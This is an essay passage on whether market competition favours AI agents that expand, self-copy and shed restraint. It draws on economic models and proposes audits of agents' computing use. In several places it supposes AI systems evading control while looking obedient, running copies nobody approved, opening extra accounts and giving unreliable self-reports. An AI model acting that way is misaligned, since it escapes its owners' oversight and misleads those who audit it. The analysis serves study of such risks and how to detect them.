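Even an agent with unlimited ambition may settle into a routine. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model, meaning what the firm does and the resources it uses. Each agent tries to maximize its firm's market value and can choose from billions of business models, but it learns only from the ones it tries.

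Suppose an agent runs a repair shop that earns $200,000 a year. It believes that selling maintenance contracts would earn $150,000, although the true figure is $300,000. So it keeps doing repairs, and its forecasts for the repair shop become nearly perfect. Because it never sells a contract, nothing corrects its mistake. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* proves that markets of such agents eventually reach a state like this, in which new business models become rare and profits can stay high.

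A human manager could start the agent exploring again by adding an idea it had never considered. But if profits are good enough, the manager has little reason to risk it. The result is a kind of restraint that doesn't depend on anyone having a modest goal. Similarly, Winter's satisficing firms survived because their rivals hadn't found anything better.

This may not keep firms small, though. An agent that settles on opening another identical shop every month has stopped exploring, but its firm is still expanding. The model also assumes that only humans can notice that the list of options is incomplete. An agent able to question its own list could start exploring again without human help.

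### Growth without a change of values

Even if competition favours expansion, AI systems might keep whatever values they began with. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they eventually want to do with them. Natural selection would then favour patience over selfishness, much as Blume and Easley's market favours patient owners.

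Suppose agents run three foundations that start with equal wealth and each earn 5 percent a year. The first plans to cure diseases next century, and the second plans to build statues of its founder. Both reinvest everything, so after fifty years each is about 11.5 times as rich. The third spends 3 percent of its wealth each year on helping people who are alive now, so it grows by 2 percent a year and is only 2.7 times as rich. Competition has favoured the two that reinvest, despite their different goals, and has reduced the third foundation's share of their combined wealth from a third to about a tenth.

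Christiano thought human history looked different partly because people can't copy their values exactly. A foundation that grows has to hire staff, whose own values gradually influence what it does. An AI system might avoid this by running copies of itself that share its goal.

Christiano's argument gives little reason to hope for restraint, because in it an agent protects its values by expanding as fast as its rivals. A hospital that wants forty beds does not need this strategy unless a growing rival threatens those beds.

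Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, doubts that people with different values can grow equally fast. He models groups whose share of the population rises if they spread faster than average. In one example, 1 percent of people care about the long-term future, have values that Christiano would like, and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics make up 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everybody else spreads at 1. The first group grows to just over 20 percent and then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. The rates are invented, and Crawford argues that nobody knows which group would really spread faster.

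He also argues that fanatics are more willing to seize power and ignore moral limits. Hendrycks's agent that only tries not to get caught has the same advantage. An agent can pursue almost any final goal by gathering resources first, but if it refuses to lie or steal, it can't copy a rival's plan that involves either. Competition may therefore remove the limits on how agents pursue their final goals, including a promise not to expand, without changing the goals themselves.

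Some goals are also easier to delegate than others. An owner can check whether an agent made money much more easily than whether it improved people's lives. If AI managers are most reliable at work that is easy to check, they will help profit-seeking organizations grow before they help most charities grow.

### What would make restraint last

Lo and Zhao model a population of AI systems that depends on people. Copies of the same system tend to fail together, and people decide which systems to restore afterwards. Helping people takes resources that a system could have used to copy itself, but it is worthwhile as a kind of insurance if people restore the systems that helped them. Benefits that people share with every system don't make helping worthwhile, because selfish systems receive them too.

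In this model, helpful behaviour disappears if people can't tell which systems helped, or if systems become good enough at restoring themselves. It can also disappear because checking takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person would rather leave it to others. Very strict penalties don't solve the problem when checks are poor, since systems may then gain more by looking obedient or evading control than by obeying.

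The same conditions would apply to restraint. Rules would have to keep people in charge of copying, so that no agent could pay for new copies of itself without their approval. They would also need to cover every firm in a market, because a retailer that accepts a limit on its agent can lose customers to one that doesn't. Regulators would need to withdraw a model quickly when its copies break the limit, and to pay for the checks that individual customers would rather leave to others.

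Buyers can reward restraint only if they can see it. Airline passengers learn about crashes from the news, but a company may never notice that its agent has opened extra accounts or is running more copies of itself than it needs. So's results also suggest that the company should not rely on the agent's own reports, especially if it has told the agent to maximize profit. Independent auditors could compare the resources agents use with what their tasks require.

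Owners would have to be able to limit expansion, which is easier if they don't need outside investors and nobody can buy the organization against their will. AI developers competing for billions of dollars are poorly placed to keep such limits, as OpenAI and Anthropic found. A foundation that uses AI agents to run one hospital might keep them for generations if it controls its building and has several suppliers of computing.

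To find out whether restraint is failing, auditors could give each new generation of agents the same job, which needs 20 hours of computing, and permission to use 100. They would record how much computing each agent uses after finishing the job and compare that with how many customers choose it. If, among agents of similar quality and price, those that use more of this extra computing sell better, the covariance in Price's equation is positive and competition is favouring expansion. A more urgent warning would be agents that keep running copies nobody asked for and pay for them with their own earnings, because refusing to buy those agents would no longer stop them from spreading.
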